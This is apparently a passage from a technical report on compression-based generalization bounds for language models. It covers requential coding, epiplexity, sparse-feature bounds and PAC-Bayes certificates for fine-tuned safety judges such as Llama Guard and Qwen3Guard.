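Finzi and colleagues write that the gap is usually extremely small in practice compared with the other two parts of the risk, at least for models that see their training data only once or a few times, but they don't give a measured value. Their bound allows a gap of about 2 nats, which is as large as a good model's training loss. A model with a training loss of 2 nats, equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, could have a loss of 4 nats on redrawn tokens, equivalent to choosing among 55, and still satisfy the bound.

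The bound therefore rules out severe overfitting but does not explain why there is almost none. The trend with size doesn't explain it either, because the two terms that make up most of the penalty stay constant as models grow. The certified gap can approach zero only if C falls, which requires larger compute-optimal models to need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues give two arguments that they do.

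The first concerns rounding. Near the trained weights, the increase in loss from a small change depends mainly on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian matrix H records for every direction in the space of weights. Rounding does little harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Using an analysis of the QuIP method, they show that keeping the increase in loss below Q takes about

b ≈ log₂( Tr(H^½) / √(NQ) )

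bits per weight, apart from small terms. Tr(H^½) is the sum of the square roots of the curvatures. If it grows more slowly than √N, larger models need fewer bits per weight.

There is little evidence for this condition. The paper plots curvatures only for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and a single size can't show how the sum grows with N. Finzi and colleagues conclude from the rapid decay of the curvatures that the sum grows more slowly than N, but their formula requires it to grow more slowly than √N. Some curvatures were also negative, which the derivation does not allow, so the researchers shifted all the curvatures upward. The version of QuIP in the argument would take far too much computation to run. With practical methods, larger models do lose less from rounding, although the effect is weak with GPTQ.

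### How much a model absorbs

The second argument is based on how much information training has put into the model, without reference to the weights. An untrained network contains almost no information, since a seed is enough to regenerate it, so the rest of a trained model's information comes from the data.

Prequential coding can estimate the amount. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of training text using the network's predictions, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that piece. Both then train their networks on it identically, and the sender encodes the next piece with the updated predictions. At the end, the receiver has the whole data set and the trained model. The total length of the message is the sum of these losses, which is the area under the training curve.

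This message is mostly data, so Finzi and colleagues isolate the model's share by subtracting the number of bits the finished model would need to encode the same data. The difference is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. For example, if a model with a billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, and its loss averages 3 nats per token over the run and ends at 2.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 20 billion = 10 billion nats, or about 14 bits per parameter.

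If the loss falls according to the B / D^β term in the scaling law, this area grows in proportion to D^(1−β). With a fitted β of 0.37, ten times the data gives only about 4.3 times the information, while a compute-optimal model has ten times as many weights to store that information. Measured training curves for Pythia gave a similar result, about 600,000 · N^0.5 bits, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent.

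For all the Pythia models, this estimate is larger than the size of the weights at 4 bits each, so it gives worse bounds. The two curves would cross at 20 or 30 billion parameters (the paper gives both figures), which is beyond the largest Pythia model.

Dividing the estimate by D makes C proportional to D^(−β), so it falls as models grow. The smoothing term, √(2C), shrinks most slowly, so Finzi and colleagues propose that the generalization gap is at most of order D^(−β/2). At this rate, ten times the data would reduce the certified gap by about a third. They suspect that a better treatment of the unbounded loss could remove the square root. The gap would then shrink as fast as the B / D^β term in the scaling law and could be part of that term, which would explain why nobody notices it.

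The proof already contains part of this improvement. Before simplification, the smoothing cost is (1 + C) ln(1 + C) − C ln C, which for small C shrinks almost as fast as C. At C = 0.01, it is 0.06 nats, compared with 0.14 for √(2C). But the loss-variation term also contains √C, and S does not approach zero, because text stays partly unpredictable. Improving the smoothing term alone would therefore not achieve D^(−β).

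A more serious problem is that the estimate is not the length of a valid code. The full prequential message is a valid code, since a receiver can rebuild the model from it. But its length in nats per token equals the average training loss, so C would be above 2 and C ln V above 20 nats, about twice the loss from a blind guess. Subtracting the data's share lowers C, but the result is a difference between two lengths, not the length of a message that a decoder could use to rebuild the model. The subtraction can also remove too much, because the finished model's code for the data may not be the shortest possible. If a shorter one exists, the model contains more information than the estimate allows. *Requential Coding* therefore calls the estimate non-rigorous. The bounds that Finzi and colleagues computed with it are projections of what a good enough code might certify.

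The estimate may still be conservative. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) relates it to a valid code in which a model learns from text chosen by a fixed teacher model, and argues that better teachers would give shorter codes. This relies on several approximations, including that training on the teacher's text goes much like training on real text. *Requential Coding* later supported the downward trend in C with a valid code that does not need the subtraction.

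Even with a valid code, the argument would still assume the shape of the training curve. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the argument shows a model's complexity is low without explaining why. If the loss followed a different curve, the model could absorb information at a different rate, and the gap might not shrink in the same way.

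## Counting what training taught the model

At 4 bits per weight, a network with a billion parameters takes up 4 billion bits, whether it was trained on a few sentences or on the whole web. The network trained on a few sentences must have a far shorter description, because anyone with the random seed and those sentences can repeat the training. But this is rarely visible in the weights, since they are usually neither sparse nor built from smaller matrices. *Requential Coding* gives this as a reason to describe the training run instead, so that the decoder can repeat it.

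### What a prequential code includes

Prequential coding, introduced in the last section, does this by sending the training text, compressed with the network's own predictions as it learns. Let Xₜ be the batch at step t, Pₜ the network's predictions at that point, and P* the true distribution of the text. The expected length of the message is

Σₜ H(Xₜ) + Σₜ E[ KL(P* ‖ Pₜ) ]

The entropy H(Xₜ) is the number of bits that even a perfect predictor would need. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P* ‖ Pₜ) is the number of extra bits needed because the network's predictions differ from the true distribution P*.

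Both sums are much larger than a description of the model needs to be. Suppose the training data are a million fair coin flips. A network that starts out giving heads and tails equal probability has nothing to learn from them, but the message still takes a million bits.

For the second sum, suppose a text has an entropy of 3 bits per token and the network's loss is 5 bits per token. The message then includes 2 bits per token for the difference between the network and the true distribution, even though training on this batch may remove only a small part of that difference. The next batch adds almost 2 bits per token for what remains. For models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the prequential code was longer than the weights would be at 32 bits each.

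Finzi and colleagues subtracted the finished model's loss on the same data, which does not give a valid code. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets the difference as a measure of how quickly the model learned, so that a simple model is one that needs few examples. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper limit on a description length for the trained weights. They derive a generalization bound from that length. In their experiments on the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between the difference and the generalization error was above 0.9. The theorem doesn't cover a language model that reads its training text once, because its loss on that text is still 2 or 3 nats per token.

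Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the finished model's loss on test data instead. They want to know whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had, so their measure should not count memorized noise. With random labels, the measure is close to zero.

A generalization bound has to count memorized noise. Suppose a network memorizes random labels from ten classes. Each label takes 3.3 bits to send, because the network can't predict a label it hasn't seen. The trained network can reproduce the labels with almost no further bits, so subtracting its training loss leaves nearly all of the 3.3 bits per label. Subtracting its test loss instead would leave nothing, because that loss is at least 3.3 bits per label on average. The test loss is also what the bound is supposed to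 limit, so we can't assume we already know it.

### One step of requential coding

Shikai Qiu, Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced requential coding in July 2026. It uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on real text in the usual way. The student, which is the model that the code describes, trains only on text from its own distribution, and the teacher determines which samples it uses. The encoder and decoder share the student's starting weights, its update rule and the seed of a random number generator. Each training step then works as follows:

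1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from the shared seed.
2. The encoder compares each candidate's probability under the teacher with its probability under the student. It accepts one candidate by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The encoder records the candidate's number.
4. The student trains on the accepted batch.

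The decoder has an identical copy of the student and the same seed, so it can regenerate the accepted batch from its number and train on it without the teacher or the real text.

Consider a language with four symbols and a batch that contains only one of them.

| Symbol | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Teacher's probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
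| Chance that the encoder accepts it as a candidate | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last row comes from rejection sampling, the simplest acceptance rule. We divide the teacher's probability by the student's and rescale the ratios so that the largest is 1. Suppose the first candidate is C. The encoder accepts C a quarter of the time, but this time rejects it. The second candidate is A, which the encoder always accepts, so it records the number 2. The decoder regenerates candidate 2, gets A, and trains its student on it.

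The chance that a given candidate is A and the encoder accepts it is 1/4. The corresponding chance is 1/8 for B and 1/16 each for C and D. These chances are proportional to the teacher's probabilities, so the accepted symbol follows the teacher's distribution even though the student generated it.

The divergence between the two distributions is

KL(teacher ‖ student) = ½ log₂ 2 + ¼ log₂ 1 + ⅛ log₂ ½ + ⅛ log₂ ½ = 0.25 bits

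A message about a single symbol can't get this short. Here the candidate's number takes about 2 bits on average, as many as naming the symbol directly. The saving appears when one message covers a large batch. With a more efficient acceptance rule, Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected length of a message is at most

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits

where KL is now the divergence for the whole batch. For 524,288 independent symbols from the toy language, the KL is 131,072 bits and the other terms add only about 39. Sending one particular batch with the student's predictions would take 2 bits per symbol, or 1,048,576 bits in total.

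A typical batch from the teacher is about 2^131,072 times as probable under the teacher as under the student. The encoder therefore has to search through about that many candidates to find such a batch, and a number that large has about 131,072 binary digits.

The code is short because any typical batch works. If the data are coin flips, the teacher and student agree, so the KL divergence between them is zero and only a few bits of overhead remain. If the student's loss is 5 bits per token and the teacher's is 4.9, the message takes roughly 0.1 bits per token, however far both models are from the true distribution. The real text can influence the student only through the recorded numbers, so the student can't have memorized more about it than those numbers contain.

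### Keeping the teacher close

The total length is approximately the sum of the divergences over all training steps, so the teacher should stay close to the student while still improving its predictions. Qiu and colleagues start the teacher as an exact copy of the student and train it with the same settings. They also use two techniques to reduce the divergence.

The first is teacher smoothing, in which the researchers generate the student's training data from a moving average of the teacher's recent weights. The teacher's weights fluctuate from step to step depending on which texts are in the latest batch, and without the averaging, the student would need extra bits to follow these fluctuations.

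The second is iso-loss projection. Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, and following those differences takes bits even when it doesn't improve the student's loss. At certain steps, the encoder replaces the teacher with a copy of the student, pauses the student, and trains the new teacher on real text until it matches the old one's loss. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. The first reset is at step 100, and each later reset comes after 1.5 times as many steps as the one before. Retraining the teacher adds no bits because the student generates nothing in the meantime, but it requires more real text.

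No computer could search through 2 to the power 131,072 candidates, so Qiu and colleagues never transmitted a model. The bound only requires that a short code exists, even if nobody can find it. To measure the code's length, they drew each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the same distribution, and added up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The formula above gives an expected length, so they also estimated how much longer the actual code might be. For a FineWeb model with 100 million parameters, the excess was below 1% with 99% probability.

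### How short the codes are

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on web text and on CIFAR-5M, a dataset of millions of small images. They converted each image to greyscale and presented it as a sequence of pixels.

| | OpenWebText | CIFAR-5M | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Next character | Brightness of next pixel | Next GPT-2 token |
| Vocabulary | 96 | 256 | 50,257 |
| Loss from blind guessing (nats) | 4.56 | 5.55 | 10.82 |
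| Parameters in the tests of model size | 1.7 to 247 million | 1.7 to 247 million | 14 million to 1 billion |

The main comparison of codes used models with about 100 million parameters, all trained on 2 billion tokens. Requential coding took between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as prequential coding. On all three data sets, it also took fewer bits than storing the weights at 4 bits each, even assuming that rounding them does no harm. The margin was wide for OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M.

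They then compared models of different sizes at equal loss, using the final loss of the smallest model as the target. The larger the model, the shorter its code was when it reached the target, even as the number of parameters grew roughly a hundredfold. For the larger models, the code took less than one bit per parameter, which is less than any method that stores each weight separately can achieve. The code is shorter because larger models learn more from each token, so they reach the target in fewer steps and need fewer messages. This compares a large model early in its training with a small one at the end, so it doesn't imply that the fully trained large model has the shorter code.

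Ensembles show the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of one, two, four and eight models, each with 77 million parameters, on FineWeb and averaged their predictions. All the models in an ensemble learned from the same synthetic text, so a single series of messages described the whole ensemble. Larger ensembles followed the teacher more closely and needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of a single model, even though the ensemble of eight has eight times as many weights as one model.

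Part of this advantage comes from computation. Decoding a large model means repeating a large training run, and neither the code length nor the bound includes that computation. Qiu and colleagues think small models might also have shorter codes if the encoder and decoder used more computation, for example by compressing the small models' training data with a larger model.

### The resulting bounds

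Putting these code lengths into the formula from the last section bounds the student's loss on redrawn tokens in the teacher's training contexts. In the fixed-data experiments, every model had 2 billion tokens of real data. On OpenWebText, the bound fell from 1.51 nats per character for the model with 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 for the one with 247 million. The bounds based on 4-bit weights got worse as the models grew, like the LLaMA 2 bounds.

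For a 247-million-parameter model with compute-optimal training, at 20 tokens per parameter, the certified gap on OpenWebText was down to 0.26 nats. If the loss varies about as much as it did for the Pythia models, that gap corresponds to a code of roughly 0.4 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 4 bits would give a gap of about 1.3 nats.

These losses are per character, which is part of the reason they are small, and we can't compare them directly with the per-token losses elsewhere in the report. A GPT-2 token covers about four characters of English, so over a token's length of text, a gap of 0.26 nats per character is about 1 nat, and the bound of 1.38 nats per character is about 5.5 nats.

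The FineWeb models allow a fairer comparison with earlier work because they predict ordinary tokens. For compute-optimal language models, Qiu and colleagues report codes of about 1 bit per parameter. Under the same assumption about variation in the loss, this code length gives a gap of about 0.7 nats per token, compared with 2.1 for 4-bit weights. A gap of 0.7 nats still allows the effective number of choices per token to double.

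Code length per parameter also fell as models grew. On both CIFAR-5M and FineWeb, a power law fit the trend once the researchers left out the smallest models. If the trend continues, the number of bits per training token approaches zero, and so does the certified gap. This supports Finzi and colleagues' projection with a valid code, but the conclusion is still an extrapolation from fits to the five largest models in each series. The largest had a billion parameters, and nobody has checked the trend at the size of deployed models. Convergence would also be slow, because part of the gap depends on the square root of the code length.

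Qiu and colleagues also computed the bound for a model that reads the same 100 million tokens repeatedly. Each pass lowers the training loss but lengthens the code without adding data points. The bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, which they describe as predicting gradual overfitting. It is plausible that repetition eventually causes overfitting, but the bound can't show when the test loss will start to rise. The code gets longer with every training step, even if the model forgets some of what it learned. Qiu and colleagues list this as an open problem, since a code that left out forgotten information would be shorter.

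The guarantee also applies only to the student, which approximates the teacher much as a quantized model approximates the original. Someone who wants a certificate for a deployed model would have to train a student from it, which takes a full training run and a suitable sequence of teachers, whereas quantization needs only the finished weights. Requential coding suits models that already learn from another model's output, because the student is then the model people use.

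### Learnable information in data

If a code contains only what training added to the model, its length also shows how much there was to learn from the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* turns this idea into a definition. For a data set X and a limit on computing time, it considers every program P that can predict the data within that limit, and picks the one that minimizes

length of P + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

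The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with this much computing time can learn. The second term is what remains unpredictable. For a million coin flips, the best program is a short one that guesses, so the epiplexity is almost zero and the unpredictable part is a million bits.

The limit on computing time matters, as an experiment with cellular automata shows. In a cellular automaton, a fixed rule updates each cell in a row to 0 or 1 based on its current value and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models learned the pattern quickly and then had nothing more to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, as if the results were random. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally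 short, and an observer with enough time could run any of them.

Five billion tokens of OpenWebText had more epiplexity than the same number from chess games or CIFAR-5M. The images contained the most total information, but over 99% of it was unpredictable pixel detail. Qiu and colleagues also found that text ranked above images, with random strings and simple repetition far below both. The ranking depends partly on how the data are tokenized. In a separate estimate based on scaling laws, encoding images in larger units raised their epiplexity considerably.

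High epiplexity can help a model with other tasks. The researchers trained models on chess records in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The position-first format is harder to predict, and models trained on it had higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, these models were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The researchers emphasize that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

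A model with high epiplexity has learned a lot of structure, but it can still have a tight generalization bound if it was trained on enough text. This is because a longer code loosens the bound only through its length in bits per training token.

### Counting active features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, propose measuring complexity by what happens inside a model as it reads. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use such dictionaries because individual features often correspond to recognizable concepts. If the dictionary has m features and P of them are ever active in a sample of text, the sparse semantic dimension is

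SSD = P · ln( e·m / P )

This is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features out of m. It replaces the description length in the square-root penalty for independent sequences. The bound also includes the measured loss when the model is restricted to the chosen features, the change in loss from rewriting the layer, and a term for inputs that need other features.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
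|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 24,576 | 16,384 |
| Active features | 24,399 | 16,001 |
| Measured loss (bits per token) | 7.37 | 6.43 |
| Bound | 14.84 | 13.60 |
| Blind guessing | 15.62 | 17.97 |

Both bounds are non-vacuous, but they count only the choice of features. The proof treats the language model and the dictionary as fixed before anyone draws the evaluation data (70,000 sequences of 32 tokens each), so the description doesn't have to include either. With that many sequences, a description longer than about 200,000 bits would make the bound vacuous, and the half of GPT-2's dictionary that turns features back into activity alone contains 19 million numbers.

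Leaving them out is legitimate because the evaluation text is fresh, but the procedure then becomes a held-out test with extra penalties. Testing GPT-2 directly on the same sequences would guarantee a loss below 8 bits, since the statistical margin for a fixed model is less than 0.1 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct test gives a tighter limit, but they defend their bound as an explanation because it links generalization to the sparsity of the model's internal features.

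Their measurements give little support for this explanation. Each input activates only a few dozen features, but the bound depends on how many are active across the whole sample, and for GPT-2 that is more than 99% of the dictionary. The formula also greatly overestimates the number of possible choices in this range. Choosing 24,399 features out of 24,576 is the same as choosing 177 to leave out, and the logarithm of the number of ways to do that is about 1,050. The formula gives about 24,600, which is more than the logarithm of the number of all possible subsets. Counting exactly would reduce the complexity penalty from 7 bits to about 1.4. If the bound allowed the whole dictionary, there would be no subset to choose and the penalty would disappear.

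The complexity term is also nearly the same for language and noise. For GPT-2, it is 6.96 bits on English text and 6.95 on random tokens. The bound becomes vacuous for random tokens, but mainly because the model predicts them badly, which is clear from the measured loss alone.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also conclude that Gemma, the larger model, has the more compressible internal structure. Its active features appeared after less text, and its complexity penalty was slightly lower. But its dictionary is a third smaller than GPT-2's, and the people who trained the dictionary chose that size. A smaller dictionary directly lowers the penalty, and most of its features probably appear after less text too. Determining whether the model's structure or the dictionary's size explains the results would require dictionaries of the same size for both models.

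## Certifying a model's answers on a task

The bounds so far limit a model's average next-token loss, but people usually want to know how often a model gets a task wrong. Error rates are easier to certify in some ways, because they need no smoothing and each labeled example can count as an independent data point. But labeled examples are scarce, and a few thousand are too few to give a useful bound when the description has to cover a whole language model.

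A task's examples can be enough to certify a model described as a small change to a pretrained one. If someone fixed the pretrained model before drawing the examples, it can be part of the decoder, and the description only has to contain what training on the task changed. Lotfi and colleagues used this approach when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on two yes-or-no tasks. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, reduced the description of the change to as little as 80 bits.

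### Judges of safe and unsafe responses

In this work, a judge is a language model that labels a conversation safe or unsafe. Developers run judges alongside a chatbot to block or escalate harmful content. A judge's population risk is the probability that it mislabels a new prompt and response, where the prompt comes from a fixed source and the response from a fixed generator. The generator includes the chatbot's settings and system prompt, so changing any of these changes the distribution that the certificate covers.

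Lamb and colleagues started from five existing judges: Meta's Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They adapted each one to four public data sets, which define "unsafe" differently.

| Data set | Examples used | What the judge labels | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | Response to an attempted jailbreak | Ten open-weight models |
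| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | Prompt only | None |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | Prompt and response together | Mistral 7B |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | Response | Alpaca 7B |

The same examples were used to fine-tune the judge and to compute its certificate. The certificate was compared with the judge's error on a separate test set.

### From 576 bits to 80

Ordinary LoRA, even at ranks of 1 to 4, produced descriptions of 0.8 million to 28 million bits on BeaverTails. That is at least 2.7 bits per example, more than enough to store every safe-or-unsafe label.

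The shortest adaptations build on TinyLoRA, a method from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It changes a weight matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + UΣ( v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ )Vᵀ

A singular value decomposition breaks W₀ into simple components ordered by strength, and TinyLoRA builds U, Σ and V from only the few strongest. Each P is a small random matrix that the decoder regenerates from a seed. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and in the most compact version all the matrices in one layer share these numbers.

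The larger Llama Guard has 32 layers, so training one number per layer adjusts 32 numbers, which take 64 bits at 2 bits each. Rounding also needs a scale to convert the stored integers back into real values. One 16-bit scale per layer would add 512 bits, eight times as much as the numbers themselves, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues used a single scale for the whole model, which reduces the total to 64 + 16 = 80 bits. They call this version LoRA-GT.

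At this setting, the stored integers can only be −1, 0 or 1. Fine-tuning therefore consists of a three-way choice for each layer (add a fixed random change, subtract it, or do nothing) and one number that sets the size of all the changes. The actual descriptions are slightly longer because they also record the seed and which settings the researchers picked.

Such coarse rounding can undo much of the training. If the scale is large enough to represent the largest of the 32 numbers, every number less than a third as large becomes zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore searched for a smaller scale, which shrinks the largest numbers but turns fewer of the others into zero. Across 60 adaptations at 2 bits, rounding raised the training risk by an average of 0.065 with the search and 0.125 without it.

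### A sharper bound for small error rates

The square-root penalty has to allow for the largest possible variation in the loss. For an error rate, this occurs when the judge is wrong half of the time, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 per example. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3, so its error rate on a sample is a more reliable estimate of its true error rate.

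The Seeger–Langford bound takes this into account by comparing error rates with the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

This measures how surprising it is for a coin that lands heads with probability p to show a share q of heads. With probability at least 1 − δ, every judge with a description of L bits satisfies

kl( R̂ ‖ R ) ≤ c, where c = ( L ln 2 + ln( (2 + √(2n)) / δ ) ) / n

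Here n is the number of examples, R̂ is the training error and R is the population error. The certificate is the largest R that satisfies the inequality.

Lamb and colleagues compute the same number from a generalized version of Catoni's bound:

R ≤ ( 1 − exp(−λR̂ − c) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ) )

The bound holds for all positive values of λ at once, so researchers can look at the data first and then choose the λ that gives the lowest bound. In Catoni's original version, they have to fix λ in advance or accept a looser bound. Allowing the later choice puts 2 + √(2n) inside the logarithm, which for 792 examples loosens the bound about as much as 5 extra bits of description would.

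This example uses the 80-bit description, 792 examples, a δ of 0.05 and an assumed training error of 10%. Encoding the description's length with the Elias delta code adds 11 bits, so L is 91. Then L ln 2 is 63.1, the other logarithm is 6.7, and dividing their sum by 792 gives a c of 0.088. The largest error rate R for which kl(0.10‖R) is at most 0.088 is about 26.9%, which is the judge's certificate.

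| Assumed training error (%) | Square-root bound (%) | Seeger–Langford bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 30.4 | 26.9 |
| 20 | 40.4 | 39.6 |
| 50 | 70.4 | 70.1 |

The sharper inequality helps a lot when the judge makes almost no mistakes, but very little when its error rate is 20%. Across the experiments, the square-root bounds were only about 1.5 percentage points looser on average. Description length matters much more. With 576 bits instead of 80 and the same 10% training error, the certified upper bound on error would be 59%, worse than tossing a coin.

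### The certificates

LoRA-GT had the lowest certificate for every judge on every data set, and ordinary LoRA's certificate was vacuous in every case. The ranges in the table cover the five judges.

| Data set | LoRA-GT certificate (%) | LoRA-GT test error (%) | Ordinary LoRA test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 36.0–39.5 | 14.3–20.4 | 8.7–11.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.8–30.5 | 13.4–20.2 | 8.0–11.6 |
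| Aegis 2.0 | 17.8–32.2 | 13.9–28.2 | 10.6–11.8 |
| BeaverTails | 16.9–22.6 | 16.2–21.3 | 14.0–14.6 |

The BeaverTails certificates are tight, at most 1.8 points above the measured test error. With 300,000 examples, the penalty is so small that most of the certificate comes from the judge's mistakes, and using more bits to reduce them is worthwhile. On average, storing each number in 4 bits rather than 2 gave lower certificates on the two larger data sets and higher ones on the two smaller sets.

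Making the judge certifiable reduces its accuracy. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the judges with ordinary LoRA. Most of this increase came from training so few numbers, not from rounding them. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight, but some of the other increases look too large for that description. The smaller Llama Guard's error rate rose from 11.8% to 28.2% on Aegis, and three of the five judges made at least 80% more errors on Egida. The comparison somewhat favors ordinary LoRA, though, because the researchers chose its setting by lowest test error and the LoRA-GT setting by its certificate.

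Description length predicted the tightness of a certificate better than the size of the judge did. Lamb and colleagues compared five kinds of adaptation in each of 40 cases (five judges, four data sets and two kinds of loss). In 39 cases, ranking the adaptations by description length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate. Size was a poor predictor. On BeaverTails, the Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters both had certificates of 17.4%, while Llama Guard, with 1 billion, had a certificate of 22.6%.

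This is partly expected from the formula, which contains the length of the adaptation but not the size of the base model. Ordinary LoRA had by far the longest descriptions and the lowest test error for all five judges on all four data sets, so the result doesn't show that shorter adaptations work better on new examples.

The result tables also omit a useful comparison with the judges before adaptation. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 86.6% on BeaverTails as released. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that the model flags. If half of the test responses were unsafe and the model flagged safe responses as often as it missed unsafe ones, this score would mean an error rate of 13.4%, lower than the 16.2% test error of the adapted and compressed version. The two test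 sets may differ, so the comparison is rough, but the adaptation may have taught Qwen3Guard little or nothing about BeaverTails. The larger Llama Guard scored only 67.9% in the same evaluation, so it had more errors for adaptation to correct.

### Certifying the judge's probabilities

A developer may want to block a response only when the judge assigns at least a 90% probability to its being unsafe, or send uncertain cases to a person. The judge's probabilities then matter as well as its labels. Lamb and colleagues derived them from the probabilities the judge assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", and measured their quality with the Brier score. If the judge assigns a probability p that a response is unsafe, the score is (1 − p)² when the response is unsafe and p² when it is safe. For example, if p is 80%, the score is 0.04 when the response is unsafe and 0.64 when it is safe.

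The Brier score also lies between 0 and 1, so the same bound applies. The certificates for the average score were 0.307 to 0.337 on Egida, 0.217 to 0.267 on OpenAI Moderation, 0.142 to 0.224 on Aegis and 0.129 to 0.160 on BeaverTails.

A judge that always outputs 50% has a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever the labels are. By that standard, all five certificates on Egida and one of the five on OpenAI Moderation are vacuous, although Lamb and colleagues count every certificate here as non-vacuous. The certificates on the two larger data sets do guarantee a better score than a constant guess of 50%.

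The certificates are less informative about calibration, which is whether responses that the judge rates 80% likely to be unsafe are unsafe 80% of the time. The average Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and the uncertainty that remains after correcting the judge's probabilities, and the certificate limits only the sum. The largest Qwen3Guard has a certificate of 0.138 on BeaverTails, which would still allow its stated probabilities to be off by about 37 percentage points in a typical case (the square root of 0.138).

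### Whether the judges had seen the examples

All of these certificates assume that the base model does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. It may already be good at the task and may have been trained on similar data. But if Meta or the Qwen team had trained a judge on those examples, it could have memorized their labels before the adaptation began. In the 792-example calculation, a judge that had memorized every label would have a training error of zero and a certificate of 8.4%, no matter how badly it did on new conversations.

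Lamb and colleagues write that the four data sets are standard evaluation sets for these judges and that they know of no overlap with the training data. The published descriptions of that data don't show whether there is any.

Llama Guard 3 has the better-documented history. For the original version, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) took prompts that Anthropic had published for harmlessness research and generated new responses with a Llama model. In-house experts labeled the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses. The researchers used OpenAI Moderation only for evaluation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta expanded the same English data for version 3. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes the additions as human and synthetic data without naming a data set.

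The Qwen team trained its judges on more than 1.19 million examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains how the team generated the synthetic examples but does not identify the sources of the human-annotated ones. It lists OpenAI Moderation, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails among its evaluation sets and does not mention Egida. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that compares many such judges, lists Qwen3Guard's training data only as "In-house Data".

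An evaluation set can influence a model without entering its training data. Lamb and colleagues drew their 1,344 examples from OpenAI Moderation, a single collection of 1,680 prompts. The Qwen team had already used this collection to compare versions of its judge with and without a third label, "controversial". If such comparisons guided the design, the base model depends slightly on the examples. This dependence is easy to correct for. A choice among a thousand versions takes 10 bits, which would raise the certificate in the 792-example calculation by about one point. Direct training on the examples can't be corrected for in this way, because nobody can say how many bits the model absorbed from them.

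The test errors offer a partial check for memorization. On BeaverTails, they come from the official test split of 33,396 examples, and all lie below the certificates. If the judges had only memorized the training split, the test errors would be much higher. On Egida and OpenAI Moderation, the test examples come from the same small public collections as the examples in the bound, so a judge exposed to one part was probably exposed to the other. A certificate that needs no held-out data would be most useful for these two data sets.

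While the training data remain undisclosed, the certificates are conditional on the base models not having been trained on the examples. To get an unconditional certificate, someone could collect and label new conversations after the base model's release, then adapt and certify the judge on those.

### Prompts as short descriptions

A prompt can also adapt a model to a task, and it needs no rounding because it is a short string of discrete tokens. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) applied PAC-Bayes bounds to prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. People and search programs find good prompts by trying many wordings on labeled images and keeping the one that works best, so the bound has to include a penalty for that selection.

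If a prior gives all prompts of the same length equal weight, encoding a prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes 15.6 bits per token, or 156 bits for ten tokens. But most of these prompts are gibberish. A prior can give more weight to natural wording, for example by using a language model's probabilities. If that model's loss on the ten-token prompt averages 4 bits per token, the prompt takes 40 bits.

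The paper states its assumption that CLIP's image encoder never saw the training images used to select the prompt, and acknowledges that this could be false in practice. The same condition remains unverified for the safety judges.

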